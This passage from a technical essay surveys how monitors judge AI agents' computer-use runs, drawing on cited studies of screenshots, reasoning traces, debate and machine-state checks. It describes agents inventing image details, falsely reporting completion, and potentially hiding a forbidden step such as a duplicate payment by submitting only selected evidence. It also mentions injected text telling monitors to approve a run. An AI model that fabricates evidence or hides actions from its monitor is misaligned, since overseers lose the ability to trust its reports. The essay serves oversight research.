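3. The monitor sees what the agent concluded and why.
4. The monitor may revise its decision, giving its reasons, and the software keeps both versions.

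Rosset and colleagues used this order with human annotators, at least two for each of 106 web agent runs. The annotators first saw the task, an unscored checklist and the trajectory, and recorded whether the agent had succeeded. They then saw the AI monitor's verdict and scores and could change their minds. They changed 34 of their outcome judgements (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure. Their agreement with the monitor rose from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.63.

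Some of these changes were clearly improvements. One annotator had accepted an agent's list of services at a parcel collection point because they sounded normal for that company. After reading the monitor's reasoning, the annotator rechecked the screenshots and found that none showed the services. In another case, the agent had set all the right filters in a used-car search but overlooked a cheaper car in the results.

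But the annotators' greater agreement with the monitor doesn't prove that they became more accurate. They had just read its opinion, so their agreement would have risen whether they had found new evidence or deferred to it. Only one of the 34 changes went against the monitor. The annotators' agreement with each other did not clearly improve. They disagreed on slightly fewer runs, but kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53 because they now judged more runs as failures, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

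A better test would show annotators some verdicts that the researchers know to be false, as Brown and colleagues did with models, or give the disputed cases to a reader who has seen neither opinion. Sun and colleagues did the latter with 81 runs on which their monitor's verdict differed from a benchmark's official label. A model from a different family judged each run without seeing either. Its verdict matched the monitor's on 51 runs and the label on 20, and was uncertain on 10. This suggests that the monitor was often right, but that treating every disagreement as a labeling mistake would have introduced new errors.

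For models, the revision step has its own problems. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them a fictitious second model's answer and its supposed accuracy. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer remained visible, and 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid it. Some of the changes in the hidden condition were random variation. The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them relative to advice that agreed. So a monitor may keep an answer only because it can see its earlier choice, or abandon one only because somebody objected.

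Deciding before seeing the first reader's conclusion therefore does not ensure that the second reader's final decision is independent. Brown and colleagues' over-trusting monitors worked out the right answer and then abandoned it, although they had not formally committed to it. In the same tests, a note placed after the trajectory was about as influential as one in the opening instructions.

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) analyses 83,265 examinations from a Scottish service where second readers started out blinded but could look at the first reader's opinion whenever they chose. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues who were more experienced than they were. The data don't show who looked, or when, so we can't distinguish deference from honest agreement. How often a pair of readers agreed was not significantly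 associated with how many cancers they found, though the study was too small to use interval cancers. De Vries and colleagues suggest that seeing a colleague's opinion could help newly qualified readers learn, a benefit that a monitor with fixed weights would not get.

The compromise differs from Scottish practice in the record made at the second step, which is also its best-supported part. If the monitor's first answer differs from the agent's, the case should count as a disagreement even if the monitor later revises its answer. Otherwise a monitor that the agent persuaded looks the same as one that agreed from the start, and the case skips arbitration, as happened in England when the second reader copied a recall. Skipping arbitration would usually do more harm with an agent, because accepting its wrong answer causes a miss, while copying a recall causes a false alarm. The revised answer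 is still useful to the arbitrator, especially if it cites evidence not considered in the first.

Keeping these disagreements creates more work for the arbiter. In England the increase was small, as readers disagreed on 3.57% of women with blinding and 3.37% without. In Scotland, a pair of readers with a kappa of 0.4 sent 36 more cases per 1,000 to the arbiter than a pair with a kappa of 0.8.

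## What a monitor can learn from the agent's words alone

The monitor design that needs the least compute leaves out the image, so the monitor can't do a blinded reading. It decides whether to accept the agent's answer from only that answer and the reasoning trace. Text takes less compute to process than dozens of screenshots, and a trace seems to show how the agent reached its answer. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, write that this is normal, and that if a person or program checks an invoice field or an agent's action at all, that checker never saw the model's input.

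### When the text carries no evidence

A monitor starts with some estimate of how often the agent is wrong. The text should change that estimate only if the agent writes differently when it is wrong. Bayes' rule makes this exact. If *W* means that the answer is wrong, *R* means that it is right, and *T* is the text, then

P(*W* | *T*) / P(*R* | *T*) = [P(*W*) / P(*R*)] × [P(*T* | *W*) / P(*T* | *R*)].

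The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the text is when the answer is wrong with how probable it is when the answer is right. If the ratio is 1, reading the text doesn't change the monitor's odds, no matter how detailed the text is or how capable the monitor is.

Suppose one in a hundred of the agent's invoice totals is wrong, and its trace for our invoice is "The total at the bottom of the page is 1,240.00." The agent would write this whether the supplier had charged 1,240.00 or the agent had mistaken the subtotal for the total. The trace is equally likely in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the monitor should still put the chance of an error at 1%.

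Other traces are more informative. Suppose the agent calls its figure a subtotal in 30% of its wrong traces and 3% of its right ones. The word's presence gives a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the chance of an error to about 9%. Its absence gives a ratio of 0.72 and lowers the chance to 0.7%. A monitor that flagged every trace containing the word would catch 30% of the errors. A larger monitor could not catch the other 70% unless those traces differed from correct ones in some other way.

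The scan is much stronger evidence. If 1,240.00 were the right total, a legible scan would almost never show 1,488.00 beside the word "Total".

Adding the image cannot make an ideal monitor worse, because it could always ignore the image and decide from the text as before. Information theory expresses this with *mutual information*, the average amount by which one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *E* records whether the answer is wrong and *V* is the image, then

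I(*E*; *T*, *V*) = I(*E*; *T*) + I(*E*; *V* | *T*).

The last term measures how much the image adds once the monitor has read the text, and it is never negative. In the invoice example, it makes up nearly all of the total, because the monitor can tell whether the answer is right by checking it against a legible scan. The guarantee that the term is never negative applies to the average over many cases, so a smudged scan can still mislead the monitor about a particular invoice.

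Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove a similar result about reasoning traces. They compare the best possible monitor that reads only the prompt with the best possible one that also reads the trace, for properties such as whether the agent's code cheats its tests. Reading the trace never makes the ideal monitor less accurate, and it raises accuracy by at most √(2*I*), where *I* is the information that the trace adds about the property. A trace that adds no information therefore can't help. These properties depend only on the prompt and the output. Whether an agent has read an invoice correctly also depends on the scan, so a monitor without the scan is missing some of the information that determines whether the answer is right.

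Anwar and colleagues distinguish two reasons why real monitors fall short of the ideal. A monitor may misunderstand how the agent's reasoning leads to its output (the *information gap*), or it may judge the property badly even when it understands the output (*elicitation error*). Extra input can therefore make a real monitor worse by distracting it, and only experiments can establish how much a given monitor gains from screenshots.

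### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford University, found that models often write convincing visual descriptions with no image at all, so such a description is not good evidence that a model used an image. The researchers built Phantom-0, a benchmark of 200 questions about images that are not provided, with ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, handwriting and number plates. They tested models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and counted a response as a *mirage* if it neither expressed doubt nor mentioned that the image was missing.

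On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. Two Gemini models transcribed the same non-existent note, one as a reminder about milk and the other as an apology. If an invoice scan failed to upload, an agent could similarly invent a total, and its report would give a text-only monitor no sign that the scan was missing.

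Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six established benchmarks, and four leading models still kept an average of 70–80% of their usual accuracy. The share varied between models. On one benchmark of microscope images, GPT-5.1 kept about 71% of its accuracy and Gemini 3 Pro about 47%, based on the published counts. Some of the retained accuracy is luck, since choosing at random among five options gives 20% accuracy.

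The most extreme result came from a small language model that cannot process images. The researchers trained it on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed the leading image-reading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers were written, which would not help with a real patient. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

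Invoice totals are much harder to guess than multiple-choice answers, so an agent that ignored the scan would usually get the amount wrong. The Phantom-0 result is therefore more relevant to invoices than the benchmark scores are. The researchers claim only that neither accuracy nor the trace can establish that a model has used an image, not that models never use images.

They say that traces written without an image showed no noticeable differences from those written with one, but they support this with examples and did not test whether readers could tell the two apart. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, come closer to such a test. They collected pairs of responses to slightly different wordings of the same question about the same image. When the image was removed, the model wrote much the same response to one wording but declined to answer the other. A simple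 classifier based on the words in the collected responses told the two kinds apart with 45–67% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A more capable reader might do better, and the labels are only a rough guide to whether the model used the image. Classifiers that used the model's internal activations were more accurate.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training produces this behaviour. Models learn by predicting the right answers to questions about images. On this objective, the best model that ignores the images does worse than the best model that uses them by exactly I(*A*; *V* | *Q*), the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. This gap is small if a model can mostly guess the answers from the questions. The training data also contain no missing or wrong images, so the model never learns to decline.

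A wrong image is the more likely problem for an agent, which might receive an outdated screenshot or another supplier's invoice. Ahmed and colleagues tested ten models with blank and mismatched images, and the models answered as if the image supported the question in 45–88% of cases. Training models to decline when given such images reduced this to 3–18%. But after this training, one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, still accepted 24% of wrong images of the same general kind as the right one, down from 38%, and declined to answer 15% of valid questions, up from 3%.

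To measure these rates, the researchers used two automated judges and compared them with human labels on 420 responses. A judge that read only the response agreed with people at a kappa of 0.47, while one that also received captions of the image reached 0.63. Both had a sensitivity of about 96%, but 60% of the second judge's flags were correct, compared with 48% of the first's. The captions probably account for only part of the difference, because the second judge was also a newer model and was told whether the image was blank or mismatched. The text-only judge got its high sensitivity by flagging answers that expressed no doubt. On ordinary invoices, that rule would also flag nearly every correct answer.

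### Traces that look grounded in the image

Even without the image, a monitor might be able to tell whether the agent relied on the image or on misleading text. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, tested this with mathematics problems contained entirely in an image, to which they added a text hint pointing to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor and another to the user. A third presented it as an exam solution obtained through bribery, and a fourth hid it in a line of debugging output.

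The researchers kept only problems that a model usually solved without the hint. They sampled ten responses with and ten without it, and measured how much more often the model chose the hinted answer with the hint. Every hint except the debugging line consistently shifted the models' answers, although the image contained everything needed to solve the problem.

A separate model then read the traces without the images and did two tasks:

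- In *hint influence detection*, the monitor knew the hint and decided whether it had influenced the answer.
- In *modality attribution*, the monitor knew nothing about a hint and decided whether the reasoning relied on the image.

The score for both tasks is sensitivity multiplied by specificity. A perfect monitor scores 1.0, and random guessing, with 50% sensitivity and 50% specificity, scores 0.25.

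Which task was easier for the monitor depended on the agent's training. Two of the agents were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained to follow requests but not specially trained in long reasoning. They wrote short traces that rarely mentioned the hint, and the monitor did better at modality attribution. In one example, the agent calculated an angle of 55°, found that this was not among the options, and chose the hinted 90° without explanation. The monitor looking for the hint concluded that the agent had ignored it, but the one that was asked about the image noticed that the answer didn't follow from the calculation.

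The pattern was reversed for the other two agents, which had been trained in step-by-step reasoning. One correctly worked out a length of 2√3 from the diagram, checked it, and then switched to 6 because the professor had given that answer. The monitor looking for the hint caught this easily. The monitor that was asked about the image judged the answer to be visually grounded, because the agent had referred to the diagram throughout.

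The long trace contained clearer evidence than the short one, since the agent wrote that it was deferring to the professor. But this admission came after a long and mostly sound derivation, and the monitor gave more weight to the derivation. In a short trace, the mismatch between the calculation and the answer is hard to overlook. The monitor's mistake on the long trace looks like what Anwar and colleagues call elicitation error, because the information was there and the monitor misjudged it. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues add that reasoning-trained agents often work the hint into a coherent argument, so a monitor unaware of the hint takes it for something the agent saw. When they tried a newer monitor, GPT-5.4-mini, on two of the agents with one hint, it did about as well at modality attribution, so a stronger monitor may not solve the problem.

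Much of a long trace may also come after the agent has settled on its answer. The researchers tracked which answer each model favoured as its reasoning progressed. When the reasoning-trained version of Qwen3-VL-8B gave a wrong answer, it had typically settled on that answer by the first step. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) warns that a model's reasoning may be a justification written after the fact, so even a correct answer can follow steps that do not match the image.

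The invoice agent could make the same kind of mistake if the supplier's email mentioned "1,240.00 plus tax" and the agent copied that figure instead of reading the scan. A monitor that had the email could look for its influence, but one with only the trace would have to judge whether the agent had read the scan, and a fluent description of the page layout could easily fool it. Modality attribution is the more realistic test because developers seldom know in advance which text will mislead an agent.

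### Contradictions inside the text

The 55° example is also the best argument for text-only monitoring, since the monitor found the error without seeing the diagram. Similarly, if the trace for an invoice lists a subtotal of 1,240.00, tax of 248.00 and a total of 1,240.00, ordinary software can detect that the figures don't add up.

Developers can make these contradictions more common by requiring the agent to copy every amount with its label, not just the total. An agent that confuses two lines is then more likely to contradict itself, which moves the likelihood ratio away from 1. This helps only with errors that break the arithmetic. An agent that never received the scan could invent a subtotal of 1,033.33 and tax of 206.67, which add up to 1,240.00 at the same 20% tax rate.

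A text-only monitor may be enough for questions that don't require the image. For example, it can tell from the instruction and the list of actions whether the agent asked for approval before paying, or whether the agent typed the same figure it later reported.

### Debate before a judge that cannot see the image

A second model that has seen the image can contradict the first. In *debate*, two AI models argue for different answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, chooses between them. In *consultancy*, only one model tries to persuade the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) distinguishes debates where the debaters are more capable than the judge from debates where they have information the judge lacks. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that judges who couldn't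 see a source text did better with debate than when they answered directly. Results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) tested this with images. Pairs drawn from four vision-language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, debated the questions on which they disagreed. Each model defended the answer it had given on its own. After two rounds, a text-only judge with 32 billion parameters received the arguments and both models' descriptions of the image. The table shows the share of disputed questions answered correctly on three benchmarks.

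| Image-reading model | Model alone | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

Debate improved on every model's own accuracy, with the largest gain for the weakest. But a developer who knew that Qwen2.5-VL was the strongest could accept its answer whenever two models disagreed, and debate was only 5.5 percentage points better than that. Consultancy with Qwen2.5-VL achieved nearly the same gain. The judge was more than four times the size of the debaters, so some of the improvement may come from its own knowledge and reasoning. The judge still got about 40% of the disputed questions wrong, although on some of them neither debater had the right answer.

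Consultancy is the closest setup to a monitor that reads an agent's defence of its own work. In it, three of the four models persuaded the judge much more often than they were right. In debate, how often the models persuaded the judge matched their accuracy more closely. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model can still mislead the judge by inventing visual details, and suggest giving the judge partial access to the image.

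Other experiments suggest why that access matters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem and another criticised it. This improved the judge's decisions for three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked far less after hearing from the critic and treated the critic's word as evidence. These judges could see the whole problem. A judge without the image can check whether a claim about it is consistent with other claims, but must otherwise take the claim on trust.

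Debate may also help people more than models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though its drop was not quite statistically significant.

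Suppose a second model reads the invoice and reports a subtotal of 1,240.00, tax of 248.00 and a total of 1,488.00. Its figures add up, so a judge without the scan has some reason to prefer them to the agent's unexplained 1,240.00. But the second model found the error by reading the scan, before any debate began. If both models had picked the subtotal, there would have been nothing to debate. A developer who can send the scan to a second debater can also send it to the monitor, which takes fewer model calls than two rounds of argument and a separate judge. Debate is more clearly useful when the judge couldn't interpret the image anyway, as when someone without medical training must choose between two readings of an X-ray.

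## Giving the monitor the images and the state of the machine

A developer can give the monitor several kinds of evidence besides the agent's words, from a text description of the screen to the files on the machine.

### Six levels of access

| What the monitor receives | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Caption or accessibility tree | The wording and settings of labelled items on the screen | Layout, and anything inside a picture |
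| Last screenshot | What was on the screen when the agent stopped | Earlier steps, and pages the agent had left |
| Selected screenshots | Requirements that those screens show | Errors on the other screens |
| All screenshots, with zoom | What the agent saw | Pages the agent never opened, and changes that no screen shows |
| Fresh capture after the run | Whether a change is still visible | Stored data that the screen doesn't show |
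| Files and databases | The exact stored values | How the result looks, and where the values came from |

An *accessibility tree* is a text outline of a screen that lists each button, link and field with its label and current value. Browsers and operating systems produce it for screen readers.

A higher level doesn't replace the ones below it. In the invoice example, the database and the saved form both match the agent's wrong figure, so the monitor still needs the scan or a readable screenshot of it. An accessibility tree would not help, because a scanned page usually appears there as a single image, without the text of the amounts.

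Sun and colleagues tested their monitor, VeriCUA, on recorded web runs using screenshots, trees or both. With screenshots alone, it judged 80.0% of the runs correctly, but its investigation settled only 33% of them and it fell back on its initial judgement for the rest. Adding trees raised the share it settled to 75% and left accuracy unchanged. With trees alone, it settled 85% and processed about a quarter less data than with screenshots alone, but accuracy fell to 76.7%. Although trees didn't improve overall accuracy, they helped in individual cases. One run ended on a screen of cheap shoes, but the tree showed that the page was a keyword search rather than the requested category and that some prices were above the limit.

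Checking only the last screenshot takes little work, but that screenshot is often uninformative. *SmartSnap* (2025), by the Youtu-Agent Team, gives the example of an agent that fills in a table correctly and then returns to the home page, so the last screenshot doesn't show the table. For other tasks, the monitor needs more than one image because it has to compare the screen before and after an action.

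In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested several monitor designs on the same desktop runs, and people judged which runs had succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the agent and the model inside every monitor. The miss rates below are approximate because they are calculated from the other published figures.

| Monitor's evidence | Accuracy | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
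| Last screenshot | 73.8% | about 23% | 27% |
| Last screenshot and list of actions | 79.8% | about 14% | 23% |
| Last 15 screenshots | 83.7% | about 24% | 12% |
| Last 15 screenshots and list of actions | 84.7% | about 23% | 11% |
| Any screenshot on request, and the live machine | 92.9% | about 11% | 5% |

Using 15 screenshots instead of one cut false alarms by more than half but left misses about the same. The extra images probably showed good work that wasn't visible on the last screen, while many failures left no sign on any screen. Only the monitor with access to the live machine did well on both measures. The designs also differed in their prompts and procedures, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of each kind of evidence.

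Live access can mean operating the programs or querying the machine with commands. When Cui and colleagues stopped their monitor from operating programs, its accuracy (now measured against the benchmark's own scripts) fell from 83.1% to 79.4%. Removing its command-line and Python tools instead reduced accuracy only to 82.0%. A monitor that operates programs can open the order history to check whether a purchase went through, but it can also change the evidence by clicking in the wrong place.

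### How the Universal Verifier chooses screenshots

Long runs contain more screenshots than a model can examine carefully in one call, and the last few may omit the decisive one. Rosset and colleagues built their monitor, the Universal Verifier, around this problem. It works as follows:

1. A model writes a checklist from the task alone. Some criteria are conditional, such as reporting the price of a window seat only if a direct flight exists.
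2. The model scores the checklist using only the agent's actions and text.
3. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion. The ratings form a *relevance matrix*, with a row for each screenshot and a column for each criterion.
4. For each criterion, software keeps the *k* highest-rated screenshots, where *k* is 5 in the published example. Ties go to the later screenshot because it is more likely to be up to date.
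5. A model writes down what each selected screenshot shows about the criterion. It then drops conditional criteria that don't apply and corrects any wrong assumptions in the checklist.
6. The model scores the checklist again with this visual evidence, which overrides the agent's claims.
7. A separate pass looks for actions that the user didn't request, such as adding a product to the cart when the task was to compare shipping costs.
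8. The model decides whether the run succeeded and locates any failures.

Choosing screenshots separately for each criterion would help with the invoice. A single ranking for the whole task might select five views of the payment form and leave out the scan. If the checklist has one criterion for reading the total and another for entering it, the scan is selected for the first.

The monitor scores the checklist both with and without images, because a model that sees a screenshot may find support in it for a claim the agent had no basis for making, and so miss the fabrication. The monitor looks more closely where the two scores differ. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the page it had opened showed 2.8%.

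Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two older monitors, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on 140 runs labelled by their own staff and 106 labelled by annotators from the company Browserbase. They also ran the older monitors on GPT-5.2, the newer model that the Universal Verifier uses.

| Monitor | Model | Staff labels: misses | Staff labels: false alarms | Browserbase: misses | Browserbase: false alarms |
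|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The newer model accounts for much of the fall in misses. On the staff-labelled runs, switching to it cut WebVoyager's misses from 45% to 10% with no change in design, although false alarms rose from 24% to 44%. When all three monitors used the same model, the Universal Verifier had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than either older monitor on those runs. On the Browserbase runs, it had far fewer misses but more false alarms. So its design does seem to help, but less than a comparison with the older monitors' original versions suggests.

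Two features of the test favour the Universal Verifier. First, its designers developed it on the 140 staff-labelled runs, which contain only about 60 failures, so its 1% miss rate may not hold elsewhere. Second, the annotators gave the Browserbase labels in the table after reading the verifier's verdicts. Compared with the labels they gave beforehand, it still missed only 5% of failures, but it rejected 62% of the runs they had labelled successful, some of which contained errors they had overlooked.

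### Letting the monitor choose what to open

The Universal Verifier rates every screenshot by a fixed procedure. A monitor can instead read the list of actions and open only the screenshots it selects. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on long desktop recordings with a median of 121 steps.

For each pair of recordings, annotators wrote two similar instructions that differed in one important requirement and recorded themselves carrying out each. Swapping the instructions then produces two failures in which every step looks competent but the result is not what the user requested. For example, one instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone carefully drawing, colouring and exporting a logo with a pentagon. After review, the benchmark had 523 successes and 850 failures.

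With this design, a monitor can't judge a run by whether it looks finished. A monitor given only the instruction and the last screenshot had a balanced accuracy of 49%, no better than chance. With the instruction and the list of actions but no images, it reached 58%. The last screenshot would be more useful for detecting ordinary failures, such as crashes or error messages, but the benchmark doesn't include them.

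On the 528 hardest cases, the effect of choosing screenshots depended on the model.

| Monitor | Misses | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole recording at once | 19.3% | 43.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5, choosing screenshots | 10.0% | 28.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, whole recording at once | 38.5% | 6.2% | 77.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, choosing screenshots | 34.6% | 24.7% | 70.4% |

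GPT-5.5 improved on both measures. Qwen, a smaller open-weight model, missed slightly fewer failures but rejected four times as many good runs. Across the whole benchmark, Qwen opened an average of six screenshots per recording and GPT-5.5 opened twelve. Qwen may have more often rejected a run because it had not found the screenshot that proved success, though Lù and colleagues did not test this.

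The comparison changes more than who chooses the screenshots. The researchers shrank each screenshot to 512 by 332 pixels to fit a whole recording into one request, and for Qwen they also combined four screenshots into one image. The monitors that chose their own screenshots could open the original files. They also ran inside different software, and Qwen's balanced accuracy with the same prompt was 71.6% in one such program and 51.2% in another. The selection of hard cases may also have disadvantaged Qwen, because the researchers picked recordings that other open-weight models had often misjudged while choosing their own screenshots. On the easier cases, choosing screenshots still helped GPT-5.5 and hurt Qwen, but Qwen lost only 2.4 percentage points.

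Unwanted side effects were the hardest failures to identify. GPT-5.5 identified 24% of them as side effects, compared with 78% of the failures to achieve the main goal, and most other models did far worse. In one recording, the user's project update went to an all-staff channel, which the instruction hadn't requested. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run, probably because the requested work was done.

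### Reading the state of the machine

Even a complete set of sharp screenshots can fail to reveal an error that is tiny or hidden. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma et al., 2026) describes a spreadsheet task in which the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into neighbouring cells. It typed both words into one cell, which looks almost the same on the screen. A program that opens the spreadsheet file can read exactly what each cell contains. A terminal window shows only the latest lines of output, so an error message may have scrolled out of view.

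Wei and colleagues wrote programs that read the state of 33 desktop applications, and compared them with a model that judged screenshots and could request more. On 120 runs that people had also judged, the programs matched the human verdict 113 times, and the model matched it 95 times.

This result partly reflects the choice of tasks. The researchers built the benchmark around outcomes that a program can check, and excluded 17 tasks with at least one requirement that a program could not fully verify. For example, a diagram's file may list two boxes and an arrow without making clear whether the arrow visibly connects them. A benchmark of design work would favour the screenshot judge more.

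State-reading programs also contain bugs. One looked for photo tags in the wrong database and reported that they did not exist, although the agent had added them correctly. To find such bugs, Wei and colleagues compared the programs' results with a model's judgements on 450 practice runs. The two disagreed on 159 runs. The program was wrong in 76 of these, and the researchers' automated process fixed 68 of the 76. The programs matched human judgements 85% of the time before the repairs, not far above the screenshot judge's 79%, and 94% afterwards. Much of the advantage of reading the machine's state therefore came from correcting the programs with another kind of evidence.

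*StructAgent* (2026) also found that each kind of evidence can correct errors made using the other. Reading files and application settings revealed runs that a visual monitor had wrongly accepted or rejected. Screenshots helped when a program had checked a misleading proxy for success or missed a confirmation that had just appeared. A monitor choosing the best of five attempts did close to chance or worse until it received detailed evidence about each attempt's steps and final state. That evidence resembled what the benchmark's checker uses, so the gain may be smaller where nobody knows in advance which data matter.

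The checking can be split between a program and a model. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) uses logs to reconstruct what was in a customer's shopping cart after each change, and uses a model only to judge what the logs can't show, such as the quality of a reply to the customer. An invoice check could likewise use a program to compare the form with the database and a VLM to read the scan.

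### VeriCUA and attested evidence

Sun and colleagues designed VeriCUA to combine these sources. It can check a recording or, after the run, the machine itself. In both settings, it looks for evidence on each requirement and chooses its next check based on what is still unresolved.

The software that runs VeriCUA's checks labels each result as attested or asserted, so the model can't relabel the agent's claim as an observation. It also rejects any finding that cites a check the monitor never ran. The labels depend on timing as well as source. A screenshot of a completed form taken before the agent clicks "Save" is only asserted evidence that the form was saved, because it shows what the agent was about to do. A screenshot taken after the click is attested evidence. The monitor can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but can't rely on it alone to conclude that the agent met a requirement.

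When the monitor has access to the machine, the software also separates persistent evidence, such as a file or a database entry, from temporary evidence, such as the current screen. A text editor can display a correct sentence that the agent never saved. The screen can therefore support a finding that a requirement was met, but only persistent evidence can confirm it.

Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA on Android phones, desktop computers and scientific software. They compared it with a model that judged the last screenshot and with a program that a model wrote for each task to inspect the machine. All three monitors used Gemini 3 Flash. Each cell gives misses, then false alarms. Runs where VeriCUA reached no verdict count as rejections.

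| Monitor | Phones (AndroidWorld) | Desktops (OSWorld) | Scientific software (ScienceBoard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot | 15% / 30% | 28% / 25% | 25% / 40% |
| Generated program | 20% / 15% | 26% / 22% | 22% / 28% |
| VeriCUA | 7% / 12% | 14% / 29% | 5% / 40% |

(The miss rates for phones follow from the published precision and sensitivity. The paper prints 15.4%, 16.9% and 7.7%.)

VeriCUA missed at most about half as many failures as the better of the other two monitors. Its true number of misses on desktops is probably lower, because about 18 of the 28 apparent misses there were runs that the benchmark had wrongly marked as failures. But on desktops and scientific software, VeriCUA flagged more successful runs than the generated programs did. It may therefore suit a developer selecting training data, who can tolerate discarding good runs, better than a company that must have a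 person check every flag.

Access to the machine is not enough by itself. The generated programs had unrestricted access to the phones, but the model wrote them without first exploring the application, and some looked for data in the wrong place. VeriCUA inspects the application before writing its checks.

Sun and colleagues ran VeriCUA on 74 phone runs with and without access to files and databases to measure what stored data add. It recognised 19 of the 33 successful runs from the screen alone and 29 with stored data. It missed 3 of the 41 failures either way. The additional access reduced false alarms in this test, probably because VeriCUA already rejected runs that lacked firm evidence. In a separate test on difficult phone runs, adding a visual check to repeated checks of stored data raised agreement with the official result to 87%, more than further checks without images did.

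VeriCUA was also better at rejecting false reports of completion, in which the agent claimed success but the benchmark recorded a failure. It rejected about 80% of these across the three environments. In one case, the agent was asked to record one video but recorded three. Both other monitors accepted the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media database. VeriCUA still accepted the remaining fifth or so of the false reports, although these were ordinary agent runs with no sign that the agents had tried to fool the monitor.

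VeriCUA's advantage was smaller on recordings, where it can't inspect the machine. It judged 87.2% of 1,019 human-labelled runs correctly, compared with 83.7% for the best of three other designs using the same model. But a single call to that model, with the benchmark's own prompt and the last five screenshots, reached 87.0%. VeriCUA's search helped mainly on the 284 hardest runs, where it reached 70.4% and the single call reached 57.0%. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 69.7% on those runs in a single call. So for recordings, a better model can do about as well as a more thorough search, though neither can find evidence that is missing from the recording.

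### Who selects the images

An agent could use its record of where it worked to point out the important screenshots and save the monitor time. *SmartSnap* goes further by having the agent choose a few steps from its history after it finishes, and giving the monitor only those actions and their results. If nothing in the history proves success, the agent can take further steps to produce proof, such as opening a browser's toolbar to show that an extension is installed.

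In *SmartSnap*, the agent submits step numbers instead of descriptions, and software copies the corresponding records, so the agent can't invent a result. The Youtu-Agent Team chose this method because an agent that writes its own summary has an incentive to leave out failures. But an agent that chooses which records to submit has the same incentive. The monitor must assume that anything missing from the evidence did not happen, so the agent has to prove each required step but can hide a forbidden one by leaving it out. For example, an agent that paid an invoice twice could submit only the first payment, and the monitor would have to assume there was no second. *SmartSnap* also penalises the agent during training for submitting more evidence, which gives it another reason to leave things out.

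An honest agent can also make a poor selection. In the invoice example, the agent believes that 1,240.00 is the total, so it might submit the screenshot of the saved form and leave out the scan. The mistake that caused the error would then also determine which images the monitor sees.

The recording system should therefore save every screenshot automatically and give the monitor access to all of them. The agent can still suggest where to look, as long as the monitor can look elsewhere. A full recording covers only the pages the agent opened, which is one reason to add a fresh capture or a database read that the agent doesn't control. No matter who selects the images, they can contain text aimed at the monitor, such as an instruction on a web page to approve the run.

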